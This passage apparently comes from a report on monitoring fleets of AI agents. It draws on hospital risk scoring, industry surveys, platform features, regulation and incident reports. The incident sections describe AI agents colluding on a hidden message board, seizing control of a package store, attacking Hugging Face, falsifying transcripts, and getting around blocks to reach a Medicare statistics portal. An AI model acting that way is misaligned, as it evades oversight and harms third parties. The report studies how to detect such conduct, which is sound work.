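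The regulator also ran continuous surveillance of death rates. With about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 trusts, it could run around 200,000 CUSUM procedures at once, although it pooled some rare conditions. The researchers first adjusted the thresholds to keep the false discovery rate below 10%, but the thresholds changed with the data, which was hard to justify to the public, so they settled on a fixed p-value of 0.001. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. In one year, the regulator received 85 alerts, including some from a university team, and pursued 42 with the trusts. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan.

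Alerts didn't always lead to quick action. Two surveillance systems had raised alerts since mid-2007 about Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that became a national scandal. The trust repeatedly blamed errors in how it recorded diagnoses, and the regulator didn't begin its investigation until March 2008. The investigation found a sustained excess of deaths and serious failures of organisation. An agent's owner could similarly blame an alert on faulty logs. The reviewer should check that explanation against the agent's sessions, and restrict the agent if the alert returns.

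### Testing the risk bands

In 2013, the CQC introduced a simpler system called Intelligent Monitoring. On each of about 150 indicators, it gave a trust 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk. The trust's risk score was its total points as a percentage of the maximum. A trust with 10 risks and 3 elevated risks on 150 indicators would have 16 of 300 points, or 5.3%. Scores of 7% or more put a trust in band 1, the highest risk, and scores below 2.5% put it in band 6. The trust in the example would be in band 3.

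All indicators counted equally, including death rates and the share of staff with a flu vaccination. A trust with an elevated death rate and no other warning signs would score 0.7% and be placed in the safest band. A fleet score that simply adds up changes in cost, speed, refusals and data access would hide the payroll alert in the same way.

Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, tested whether the scores predicted what inspectors found. The CQC had decided to inspect every trust regardless of its score, so the test could include trusts with low scores. The researchers matched 103 inspections with the latest score published before each one, on average 77 days earlier. Inspectors rated each trust outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

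| Risk bands | Inspections | Requires improvement or inadequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 50 | 39 (78%) | |
| 4–6 | 53 | 43 (81%) | |
| 1 only | 27 | | 6 (22%) |
| 2–6 | 76 | | 7 (9%) |

For poor care in general, the high-risk bands did slightly worse than the low-risk ones, and the prediction was right in only 48% of cases. Band 1 was better at identifying inadequate trusts and was right in 73% of cases, but predicting that no trust would be inadequate would have been right in 87%. Band 1 also missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts.

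Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the tool cannot predict inspection results and that the CQC should not use it to set priorities. They are right about priorities, but the data don't rule out some predictive value. Trusts in band 1 were more than twice as likely to be rated inadequate as other trusts. Only 13 trusts were rated inadequate, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it could also be real. The CQC may also have brought some inspections forward or delayed them because of other information, which could have biased the results in either direction.

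The researchers offer several possible explanations. Weighting all the indicators equally may have masked the useful ones, or figures for a whole trust may have hidden one bad ward. The ratings may also be unreliable, or inspectors may assess things that the indicators don't measure. Because about 80% of the trusts had poor ratings, even a good ranking would have saved few visits. The researchers suggest inspecting every trust in turn or choosing trusts at random.

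The CQC told a parliamentary committee that it had evaluated the overall score and looked for the indicators most closely related to ratings, and that its next system, Insight, built on the results. King's College London, where the researchers worked, quotes this reply, which gives no accuracy figure for Insight. In *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, UKRI, the public body that funds UK research, credits the redesign to the King's research.

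*Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings* describes a similar test on family doctors' practices. The model predicted 79.7% of ratings correctly, but 78.8% of practices were rated good, so always guessing "good" would have been right almost as often.

The verdicts themselves may be part of the problem. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) write in *Measurement and improvement of emergency department performance through inspection and rating* that there is little evidence that inspections assess performance accurately. The King's Fund (2025), a health policy institute, heard that some CQC staff were unclear how the regulator's current assessment framework was meant to work. An organisation should therefore have two reviewers independently judge some of the same agent sessions. If they often disagree, even a perfect risk score would appear to predict their verdicts badly.

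### Which conditions agent fleets meet

FBDetect and the risk bands differ in four ways that probably explain much of the difference in their results. Agent fleets have some of Meta's advantages and some of the hospitals' problems.

| Condition | FBDetect | Hospital risk bands | Agent fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metric quality** | Processor use is the cost that Meta wants to reduce | Indicators stand in for quality of care | Good for costs and forbidden actions, poor for judgement and honesty |
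| **Observations** | Up to millions of samples an hour | About 150 indicators per trust, updated a few times a year | Tens of sessions a day per agent, thousands per group |
| **Traceable cause** | Usually a recorded change, but often hard to identify | Many causes, few of them recorded | Recorded for the organisation's own changes, often not for providers, tools or memory |
| **Checkable verdict** | Processor use before and after a correction | Inspectors' judgement | A script for precise rules, a reviewer's judgement for the rest |

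The refund case meets all four conditions. An unchecked refund is itself the fault, the 30 agents pay 400 refunds a day, the inventory records the update, and a script can confirm each case. Methods like Meta's should work well here. A financial agent that writes three reports a week and has become less careful meets almost none of the conditions. The tone, length and cost of its reports are weak signs of carelessness, a change would take months to detect, and two reviewers may disagree about whether the latest report is worse. The organisation should rely on regularly reading such an agent's work.

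An organisation can also restore an earlier version of an agent to find out why its behaviour changed, which is impossible with a hospital. For example, it can return 15 of the 30 refund agents to the old model and leave the other 15 on the new one, while requiring approval for every refund. If lookups recover only in the group on the old model, the update is almost certainly the cause.

An organisation should test any combined risk score before using it to decide which agents go unreviewed. It can compare how often faults occur in high-scoring sessions and in randomly chosen ones. To distinguish rates of 26% and 13%, as in the 2006 hospital inspections, it would need about 145 sessions from each group, which takes a month at five random audits a day. If serious errors occur in only 1% of high-scoring sessions and 0.5% of random ones, it would need about 4,700 from each group, which takes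 more than two and a half years at the same pace. It would get an answer sooner by counting minor errors as well, provided they are more common in the agents that also make serious ones.

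## Surveys, product documents and guidance on agent fleets

An organisation can test its risk scores only on agents it knows about, and surveys suggest that many organisations can't list all their agents. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell software or advice for managing agents. They are still useful, but the results depend heavily on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

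### How many agents organisations run

Anthropic has published one of the few counts from a working fleet. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. Many of these agents may share a design, so a list of designs could be far shorter.

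An online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. A second monitor examines records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see 50. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives its flag rate as one to two per 1,000. If that rate also refers to transcripts, the second monitor processes 50 to 100 million a week, and people see one in every one to two million.

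At this scale, a daily test with a 1% false-flag rate would wrongly flag about 300 agents a day, while people review about seven cases, so software has to do almost all of the sorting. The number of decisions the software blocks doesn't show how many harmful ones it lets through.

Most organisations are at a much earlier stage. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents the latest annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. In the survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

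Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* reports that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered the survey in May and June 2026, and that 36% of them worked for large organisations. That is about 620 people, so the 40% has a margin of error of about four points either way, before allowing for the weighting by each country's economic output. The rise among large organisations is probably real, but a company scaling 15 agents in one department could give the same answer as one with 15,000.

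Estimates of fleet size vary widely. IBM (2026) cites a report by the software company Salesforce in which the average organisation uses 12 or more agents. SAP, which makes business software, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 in use by 2028. IBM also surveyed 2,000 technology executives with the research firm Oxford Economics, and the executives expected to deploy 38% more agents by 2027.

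Company size explains part of the gap, and differing definitions of an agent probably explain much of the rest, because a support agent that runs in 5,000 copies can count as one agent or as 5,000. Gartner's figure is also a steep forecast. A company whose fleet grew by 38% a year would need about 79,000 agents today to reach it in two years.

### How many can list their agents

The most quoted figure on IBM's "agent sprawl" page is that 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. The page attributes this figure to IBM's own research institute but doesn't give the sample, date or question wording. SAP LeanIX (2026), a part of SAP that sells software for mapping a company's IT systems, surveyed 228 customers online in March 2026. Çıtak (2026) describes a survey of 235 security leaders by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells identity software. SAP's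 *Business Value of AI Is Spiking* reports on another survey, conducted with Oxford Economics.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's research institute | A current and complete inventory of agents | 18% |
| SAP LeanIX | At least partial visibility into the agents in use, or into AI features in existing applications | 49% |
| SAP LeanIX | Visibility into agents' performance or conformance | 17% |
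| Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt | No full visibility into AI identities | 92% |
| IBM and Oxford Economics | Teams deploy technology faster than IT can track | 70% |
| SAP and Oxford Economics | Agree, or are unsure, that they deploy agents faster than they can govern them | 69% |

The 18% and the 49% are compatible because partial visibility is much easier to achieve than a complete list. SAP blurs the difference in its own article when it reports that less than half of the organisations have visibility into "an inventory of AI agents". The survey question was "To what extent do you have visibility into the following in your organization?", and the 49% includes people with only a partial view. The last two rows don't independently confirm the same problem, because one is about technology in general and the other counts people who weren't sure.

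The 17% with visibility into their agents' performance may be low partly because only 44% of companies had deployed any agents. Another 40% were experimenting and 14% had plans. SAP LeanIX sets the 17% beside the total for all three groups, 98%, which makes the gap look very large. If the 17% is a share of all respondents, and only companies with deployed agents could have such visibility, then up to 39% of those companies had it.

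The respondents may also have been the wrong people to ask. They were mostly enterprise architects, who plan how a company's IT systems fit together, and their teams took part in managing agents at only 34% of the companies. Just 27% thought that architects should take the lead on agents' performance. Other departments could therefore have some of the visibility that the respondents lacked. But companies that already pay for software to map their systems are probably better than average at listing agents, so the survey could either understate or overstate how well companies in general can see their agents.

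Its figures on responsibility are easier to interpret. At 37% of the companies, a designated department or team managed the agents, and at 15% the business units managed their own. At the remaining 48%, several departments were involved without a clear division of duties. In the running example, the reviewer settled the payroll alert because the inventory listed the owner to ask. At nearly half of these companies, she might first have had to find out who was responsible.

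An organisation can estimate how complete its own inventory is. IBM recommends scanning cloud environments and software interfaces for active agents, looking separately for informal ones, and repeating the search continuously. Suppose the inventory lists 1,000 agents, and an independent scan finds 600, of which 500 are on the list. The inventory contains five-sixths of the agents that the scan found, so it probably contains about five-sixths of all agents. That implies a total of

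1,000 × 600 / 500 = 1,200

The list and the scan together cover 1,100 agents, and an estimated 100 more appear in neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the scan is as likely to find an unlisted agent as a listed one. An agent on a staff laptop is likely to be missed by both, so the real number is probably higher than 100.

### What the platforms offer

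Microsoft sells a central console called Agent 365, which became generally available to commercial customers in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It gives each agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for sign-ins and access rights, so an administrator can tell apart two agents with the same design. A registry lists the agents, and Microsoft describes separate views of it for security staff and business leaders.

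AWS's guidance on anomalies, by contrast, includes little about listing agents, but explains how to measure each one and where to send the results. The table lists both companies' documented features and the work that each feature leaves to the organisation.

| Task | Documented feature | Work left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventory** | Microsoft lists each agent's capabilities, data sources, actions and permissions | Find agents outside the connected platforms |
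| **Ownership** | Microsoft identifies agents whose creator has left, and administrators can reassign them | Make sure the new owner knows what the agent is for |
| **Baseline** | AWS's monitoring service learns a normal range for each metric and keeps adjusting it | Decide whether a change was wanted |
| **Risk score** | Microsoft combines each agent's high-severity Entra alerts in one column | Estimate the possible loss |
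| **Grouping** | AWS advises correlating anomalies with deployments on a dashboard | Split a shared case by what the agents do |
| **Review queue** | Microsoft shows pending requests and ownerless agents; AWS describes three routes | Put the cases in order |

The risk column described in Microsoft's security guidance could be misleading for the example fleet. Entra deals with identity and access, so an organisation that sorted its agents by this column would be ranking them by only that kind of risk. The 30 refund agents pay out money without checks, but they use permitted tools with valid credentials, so their entries would probably stay empty. The finance agent that opened payroll files is more likely to appear in the column, although its owner had given it the assignment.

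The main overview in Microsoft's admin centre covers the last 30 days, which is sensible for approving requests or finding owners for abandoned agents but too long for detecting sudden changes. If the payments agent's error rate jumped from 2% to 40% yesterday, its 30-day average would be 3.3%.

Both companies' customers also run agents on rival platforms. Microsoft has announced a preview that copies agents from AWS's Bedrock service and from Google Cloud into its registry, according to *Microsoft Agent 365 now generally available expands capabilities and integrations*, a copy of the announcement published by its partner WWT. Microsoft promises automatic discovery and, later, the ability to start, stop or delete those agents. A screenshot demonstrates the connection by showing four agents from an AWS account. An organisation would also need to know what share of its agents the registry finds,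 which it could test by creating 50 agents in different departments and counting how many appear within a week.

SAP offers a similar product, AI Agent Hub, which covers agents from different vendors, along with the models and tool servers they use, and connects them to a customer's business processes. That connection could be more useful for triage than another list, since "pays refunds" is the property that separates the 30 dangerous agents from the 170 harmless ones. SAP describes the product's purpose but gives no figures on how many faults it has helped find.

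AWS warns against treating every anomaly with the same urgency, because teams then get alert fatigue and ignore the serious ones. It suggests sending performance anomalies, such as slow responses, to automated investigation, sending behavioural anomalies to people, and immediately escalating anything relevant to security.

The warning fits the evidence from hospitals and security teams, but sorting alerts by type is a crude way to follow it. After Monday's model update, each of the 200 support agents triggered one alert about fewer order lookups and another about lower cost. The lookup alerts would go to people and the cost alerts to software, which might well classify the agents as improved. Someone would have to notice that both sets of alerts began with the same deployment. The payroll alert would get the fastest response, while the refund agents waited in the middle queue with 170 harmless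 cases. Type is a reasonable first guess when nothing else is known about an alert, but once the organisation can estimate the possible loss, it should sort by that instead.

AWS also distinguishes three kinds of drift that need different remedies:

- Data drift is a change in what the agent receives, such as the extra complaints after a faulty product launch.
- Concept drift is a change in which output is right for a given input. The company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, and an agent that still applies the old rule is now wrong.
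- Performance drift is a decline in the quality of the output.

Restoring the old model would not change the complaints or the refund period, so a reviewer should identify the kind of drift before choosing a remedy. The reviewer can't do that from a count of escalations alone.

### What official guidance requires

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI has an addendum on agents, which applies to government agencies. Its statement AGT.8 has a compulsory part and a recommended one. Agencies *must* continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment, and this includes monitoring the whole system that the agents form. They *should* set up a "control tower", a central layer that shows which agents are running and what they cost, along with their risks, security and compliance. (ServiceNow, another software company, sells a product called AI Control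 Tower.)

The compulsory part comes with a long list of things that monitoring may include, several of which match faults from earlier sections. For example, agencies might check for stale or poisoned memory, which could have helped find the agents that kept using a calendar's old field name. They might also monitor sequences of actions instead of single ones, and changes in what an agent is authorised to do. Because the list is optional, two agencies could comply with very different amounts of monitoring.

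AGT.8 sets no limit on false alarms, response times or reviewer workload, so an agency could meet its wording with a dashboard that nobody has time to act on. Reid and colleagues' report for the same government addresses this problem more directly by including a maximum load per reviewer.

One suggestion for the control tower could make monitoring harder. The tower would ensure that each agent uses the best available model, judged by performance, cost and quality. An agency that followed this closely would change models often, and each change makes the agent's baseline less reliable. Limiting how often an agent may switch models would be safer.

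The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework is voluntary and wasn't written for agents. In it, NIST recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, resourced according to their risk priorities, monitor how the systems function and behave in production, and plan for incident response and for managing changes. These recommendations leave much open. In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues found that practitioners were still asking what to measure.

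The European Union's AI Act will require deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to monitor the systems that it classifies as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants falls into this group, whereas one that answers delivery questions normally doesn't. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must:

- monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions
- give human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
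- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that the system presents a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

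The duty to keep logs would help a fleet monitor most. Six months of records are enough to set a baseline and to search old sessions after an incident. But Article 26 applies to each high-risk system separately. A company could watch 20 recruitment agents one by one, meet its obligations, and still not notice that all 20 had become slightly harsher towards older applicants after the same update. Only a pooled comparison would reveal that, and Article 26 doesn't require one.

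### Detection time and review cost

Neither a list of features nor a survey of executives can show whether an organisation with a fleet monitor finds harmful changes sooner than one that relies on agents' owners and on complaints. IBM's survey comes closest because it covered incidents, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. The average organisation reported 54 incidents in a year, of which about 17%, or nine, took more than four hours to contain.

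IBM found 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build controls into their AI systems than at those that rely on manual governance. It also found that organisations with built-in controls deploy 16 times as many agents. If both comparisons are between the same groups, the organisations with built-in controls had about a twentieth as many incidents per agent. Controls alone are unlikely to have such a large effect. The two groups probably run different kinds of agents, or count them differently. Better monitoring might well raise the number of reported incidents, because an organisation can't report an incident it doesn't notice.

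Anthropic uses more specific measures, tracking its monitors' coverage, latency and escalation rate. In August, coverage on the main platform was 100%, and the online check usually took seconds. This latency covers only the time needed to check an action, not the weeks for which a harmful habit might pass every check before anyone recognised it. The number of escalated cases gives a rough idea of the review time needed. At half an hour each, 50 cases a week would take 25 hours. That is very little for 30,000 agents, although a team can always reduce its review time by checking less.

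To test whether a fleet monitor speeds up detection, an organisation could run it for a random half of its agents and leave the other half to their owners. Suppose the monitor halves the average detection time, and detection times vary as widely as in an exponential distribution. The trial would then need about 65 harmful changes across both halves to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. At nine serious incidents a year, each from a separate change, that would take about seven years. Including minor incidents would shorten the trial to a little over a year, though the monitor might not speed up detection equally for both kinds.

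Planting changes would be faster than waiting for real ones. The organisation could quietly alter 65 agents over a few months, using test accounts so that no customer loses money, and record when somebody notices. This would also avoid a problem with real changes, where a reviewer who finds a faulty update in the monitored half can't leave it running in the other half.

The trial should also count review time. If the monitored half took 100 extra hours of review and detected 33 changes ten days sooner on average, it would have prevented 330 days of faulty behaviour, with about 18 minutes of review for each day prevented. Paying a reviewer for 18 minutes would cost little compared with a day of faulty behaviour by a refund agent, but probably more than the $5 a day wasted by a coding agent that runs its tests twice.

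## Incident reports: changes found late or by outsiders

A trial like that would show directly whether a fleet monitor finds changes sooner. Incident reports are weaker evidence, but they describe real changes that organisations found late. Three cases are documented well enough to date most of the steps. In August 2025, Anthropic's models gave degraded answers for weeks before the company found out why. In July 2026, agents at the AI developer OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find out.

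### Three faults behind one model service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the following sequence:

- **5 August:** A routing fault starts sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. Some users complain of worse answers in early August, but Anthropic can't tell these complaints from the usual ones.
- **25 August:** A wrong setting on some servers makes several models occasionally produce absurd output, such as a Thai word in an English answer.
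- **26 August:** New code for choosing the next token exposes an older fault, which sometimes makes the most likely token disappear.
- **29 August:** A routine change in how traffic is spread over the servers sends many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jump.
- **31 August:** In the worst hour, the routing fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- **2 to 12 September:** Anthropic corrects the routing and withdraws the other two changes, one model at a time.

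Users noticed the problem first, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. On 12 September it announced in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations for each. The corrected routing reached the last outside platform about a week later.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached the models through other companies were much less affected. On Amazon's service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic, and on Google's they stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic doesn't give comparable figures for the other two faults.

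The symptoms looked inconsistent partly because three faults overlapped, each with different effects on different models and platforms. With the token fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated things such as whether debugging tools were switched on. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent back there with the next one. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual.

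Sticky routing can make a fault easier to find across a fleet by concentrating it in a few agents. If 0.8% of the example fleet's 40,000 daily sessions went wrong, that would be 320 sessions. If these were spread evenly, each agent would have about one bad session every three days, which no test of a single agent would pick up. With sticky routing, they could be all 40 daily sessions of eight agents. A per-agent baseline could find those eight within a day, provided it measured something the fault affected.

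Anthropic usually checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. The company says its evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line, sees the error message and corrects it still passes the test. Counting steps or retries would probably have been a more sensitive measure than the final result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred, which made the faults hard to reproduce.

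Average pass rates were a poor way to detect the routing fault. Suppose a model passes 90% of test questions, but only 70% when the wrong kind of server handles them. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 points. Detecting that drop with 80% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 560,000 questions before the change and as many after it. Even in the worst hour, it would have taken about 1,600 before and 1,600 after. But if the log records which kind of server answered each question, comparing the two kinds takes only about 60 questions from each.

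Anthropic could have made that comparison, but its customers couldn't see the routing. A customer with agents on several platforms might have noticed that only those connected directly to Anthropic were getting worse. A customer who sent one test request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days in early August.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, the same day as the traffic change, but Anthropic didn't connect the two at first because the change looked ordinary. A system like Meta's FBDetect, which lists every change made just before a regression, might have shown it to an engineer, but would have needed a usable count of complaints. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers, and promised better tools for investigating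 complaints.

### Agents that worked together

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

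OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to notice. This timeline comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared store of software packages.
- **About 26 May:** An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find that agents are using the store as a message board. The staff on call advise that the run need not stop.
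- **5 July:** The store has failed under heavy agent activity. Responders discover that someone has taken administrative control of it, and OpenAI rebuilds it. Tests resume on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents start a new message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 have joined.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were behind it.
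- **19 July:** A second security alert leads OpenAI back to ExploitGym. Responders begin to stop the runs about five and a half hours later.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company, which has already seen the same credentials in its own investigation. OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably involved.

The alert on 19 July concerned agents' actions inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it found the attack partly by luck. If the agents had left its internal systems alone that weekend, OpenAI might have taken longer to link them to the attack.

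Hugging Face did better with less information. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that it uses a language model to sort its security signals, and that it found the intrusion because several of them were correlated. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack records, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test beforehand whether its model will process attack records. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

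The evidence about what the agents did is stronger than the evidence about how OpenAI responded. METR and Redwood read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, but they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their text. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to the days around the attack. OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the May, June and early July signals, though that account is unflattering to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

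#### What a fleet view could have added

A fleet view could have joined the three early signals into one case, because they all concerned the same package store. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, or didn't see its significance, when the tests resumed on 7 July. A one-page summary of the May observation, the June alert and the July outage would have made the message board harder to overlook.

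But responders already knew about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the run continued. Better detection would not have changed that decision, though the automatic restriction rule from the review-queue section might have. Suppose pausing a test costs $20,000 a day in lost research, and agents that break out could do $2 million of damage a day. Pausing is worthwhile once the probability of a break-out exceeds 1%, and it was surely higher than that for agents that were already probing the network and exchanging messages.

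Individual baselines would have been little use here, since each agent was new and worked on a single task. The useful signal was in the connections between agents. The 1,200 agents on the board sent an average of about 58 messages and files each, when the expected number was zero. Counting how many agents wrote to the same shared place would have needed no statistics. In an ordinary fleet, where agents normally share documents and ticket systems, the organisation would have to compare the count with its usual level. If about five agents open a given file each day and 50 open it today, someone should read the file, though the cause may be harmless, such as a new refund policy.

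Grouping by task would also have helped. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and OpenAI now suspects that some of those 198 are impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A fleet view that listed them would have shown reviewers which agents were most likely to look for a workaround, and OpenAI could have removed the broken tasks before the run.

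However, a total count can hide a rise in serious cases. When OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. The organisation needs to chart serious cases separately, even if they are so rare that the count is usually zero.

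OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding work, to training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the run continued despite the open questions. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

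OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and it reports no false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about every unusual message would also have caught the attack, but staff might have stopped responding to its alerts by June.

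Relying on transcripts is also a problem because the agents tried to falsify them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. Either way, a fleet monitor should take its counts from logs that the agents can't write to.

### One agent and a government portal

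The Medicare case began with a routine research question about public spending on skin medicines. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

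OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that the company started because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, four weeks later, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

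The portal held aggregate statistics. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and how it handled the incident. The same review identified activity involving three other Australian health and crime-statistics bodies, although some of the data there was public.

First reports of an incident can get important facts wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. In a later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said that the model had retrieved some. An organisation that relied on the email might have left those credentials in use for another two weeks.

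Services Australia itself could have detected the access. The prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to notice it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). He said the agent had run into blocks and found a way around them. Those blocks were the earliest signal in this case, and they would have appeared in the agent's own record within minutes.

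Alerting on refusals alone would be noisy, because agents constantly meet pages they can't open when they search the web. A narrower rule would flag any research agent that runs commands or writes files on somebody else's server, which it never needs to do to look up a statistic. Even that rule would have to be extremely precise, because wrongly flagging one session in a million would produce 1,000 false alerts in a billion sessions, or about 500 hours of review at half an hour each. Blocking the action automatically would avoid most of that work, and the agent could continue with published figures.

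Statistical monitoring and random audits would almost certainly have missed a single session among billions. OpenAI found the incident because another incident had prompted a specific search of its old records. An organisation can do the same only if it keeps such records and searches them again each time it learns of a new kind of failure.

Australia set up a task force and a review of government agencies' defences after the breach. OpenAI committed to working with the government on how developers should identify and disclose such incidents. In its August report, OpenAI had promised to clarify who decides when to notify affected parties. It already had a record of the Medicare incident when it made that promise, and Services Australia heard about the incident two weeks later.

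### Comparing the delays

| | Claude's degraded answers | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Faults in shared infrastructure | Coordination between agents | One agent's action |
| **Began** | 5 August 2025 | 12 May 2026 (first message), 11 July (attack) | 18 June 2026 |
| **Earliest signal** | Users' complaints in early August | A team's observation around 26 May | Refused requests during the session |
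| **First to notice** | Users | OpenAI staff (messages), Hugging Face (attack) | OpenAI, in a later review |
| **Developer understood the cause** | By 4 September for the first fault | 20 July | By 12 August |
| **Delay** | Up to 30 days | 69 days from the first message, 9 from the attack | Up to 55 days |
| **Most suitable signal** | Comparison of groups that share a server, model or platform | Number of agents using the same channel or outside address | Rule about a forbidden action, checked before it happens |

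The delays can't be used to rank the companies. The delay for the Hugging Face attack is 9 days if counted from the break-in, or 69 if counted from the first message, which did no harm by itself. The delay also doesn't measure the damage. Every extra day of Anthropic's faults degraded more answers, so faster review would have helped its users a great deal. The Medicare agent finished its work long before anyone could have reviewed it, so only a check before the action could have prevented the access. Faster review would mainly have given Services Australia an earlier warning.

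None of the three signals in the last row could have replaced the others. A comparison of server groups would miss a single agent, among a billion sessions, entering a government portal. A rule about forbidden actions wouldn't catch a model giving slightly worse answers, because bad answers aren't forbidden. A count of shared channels would miss both problems. All three signals can use the same logs, as long as the logs record the server or model version behind each session, the outside addresses the agent contacted and the shared places it wrote to.

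### Why incidents give no detection rate

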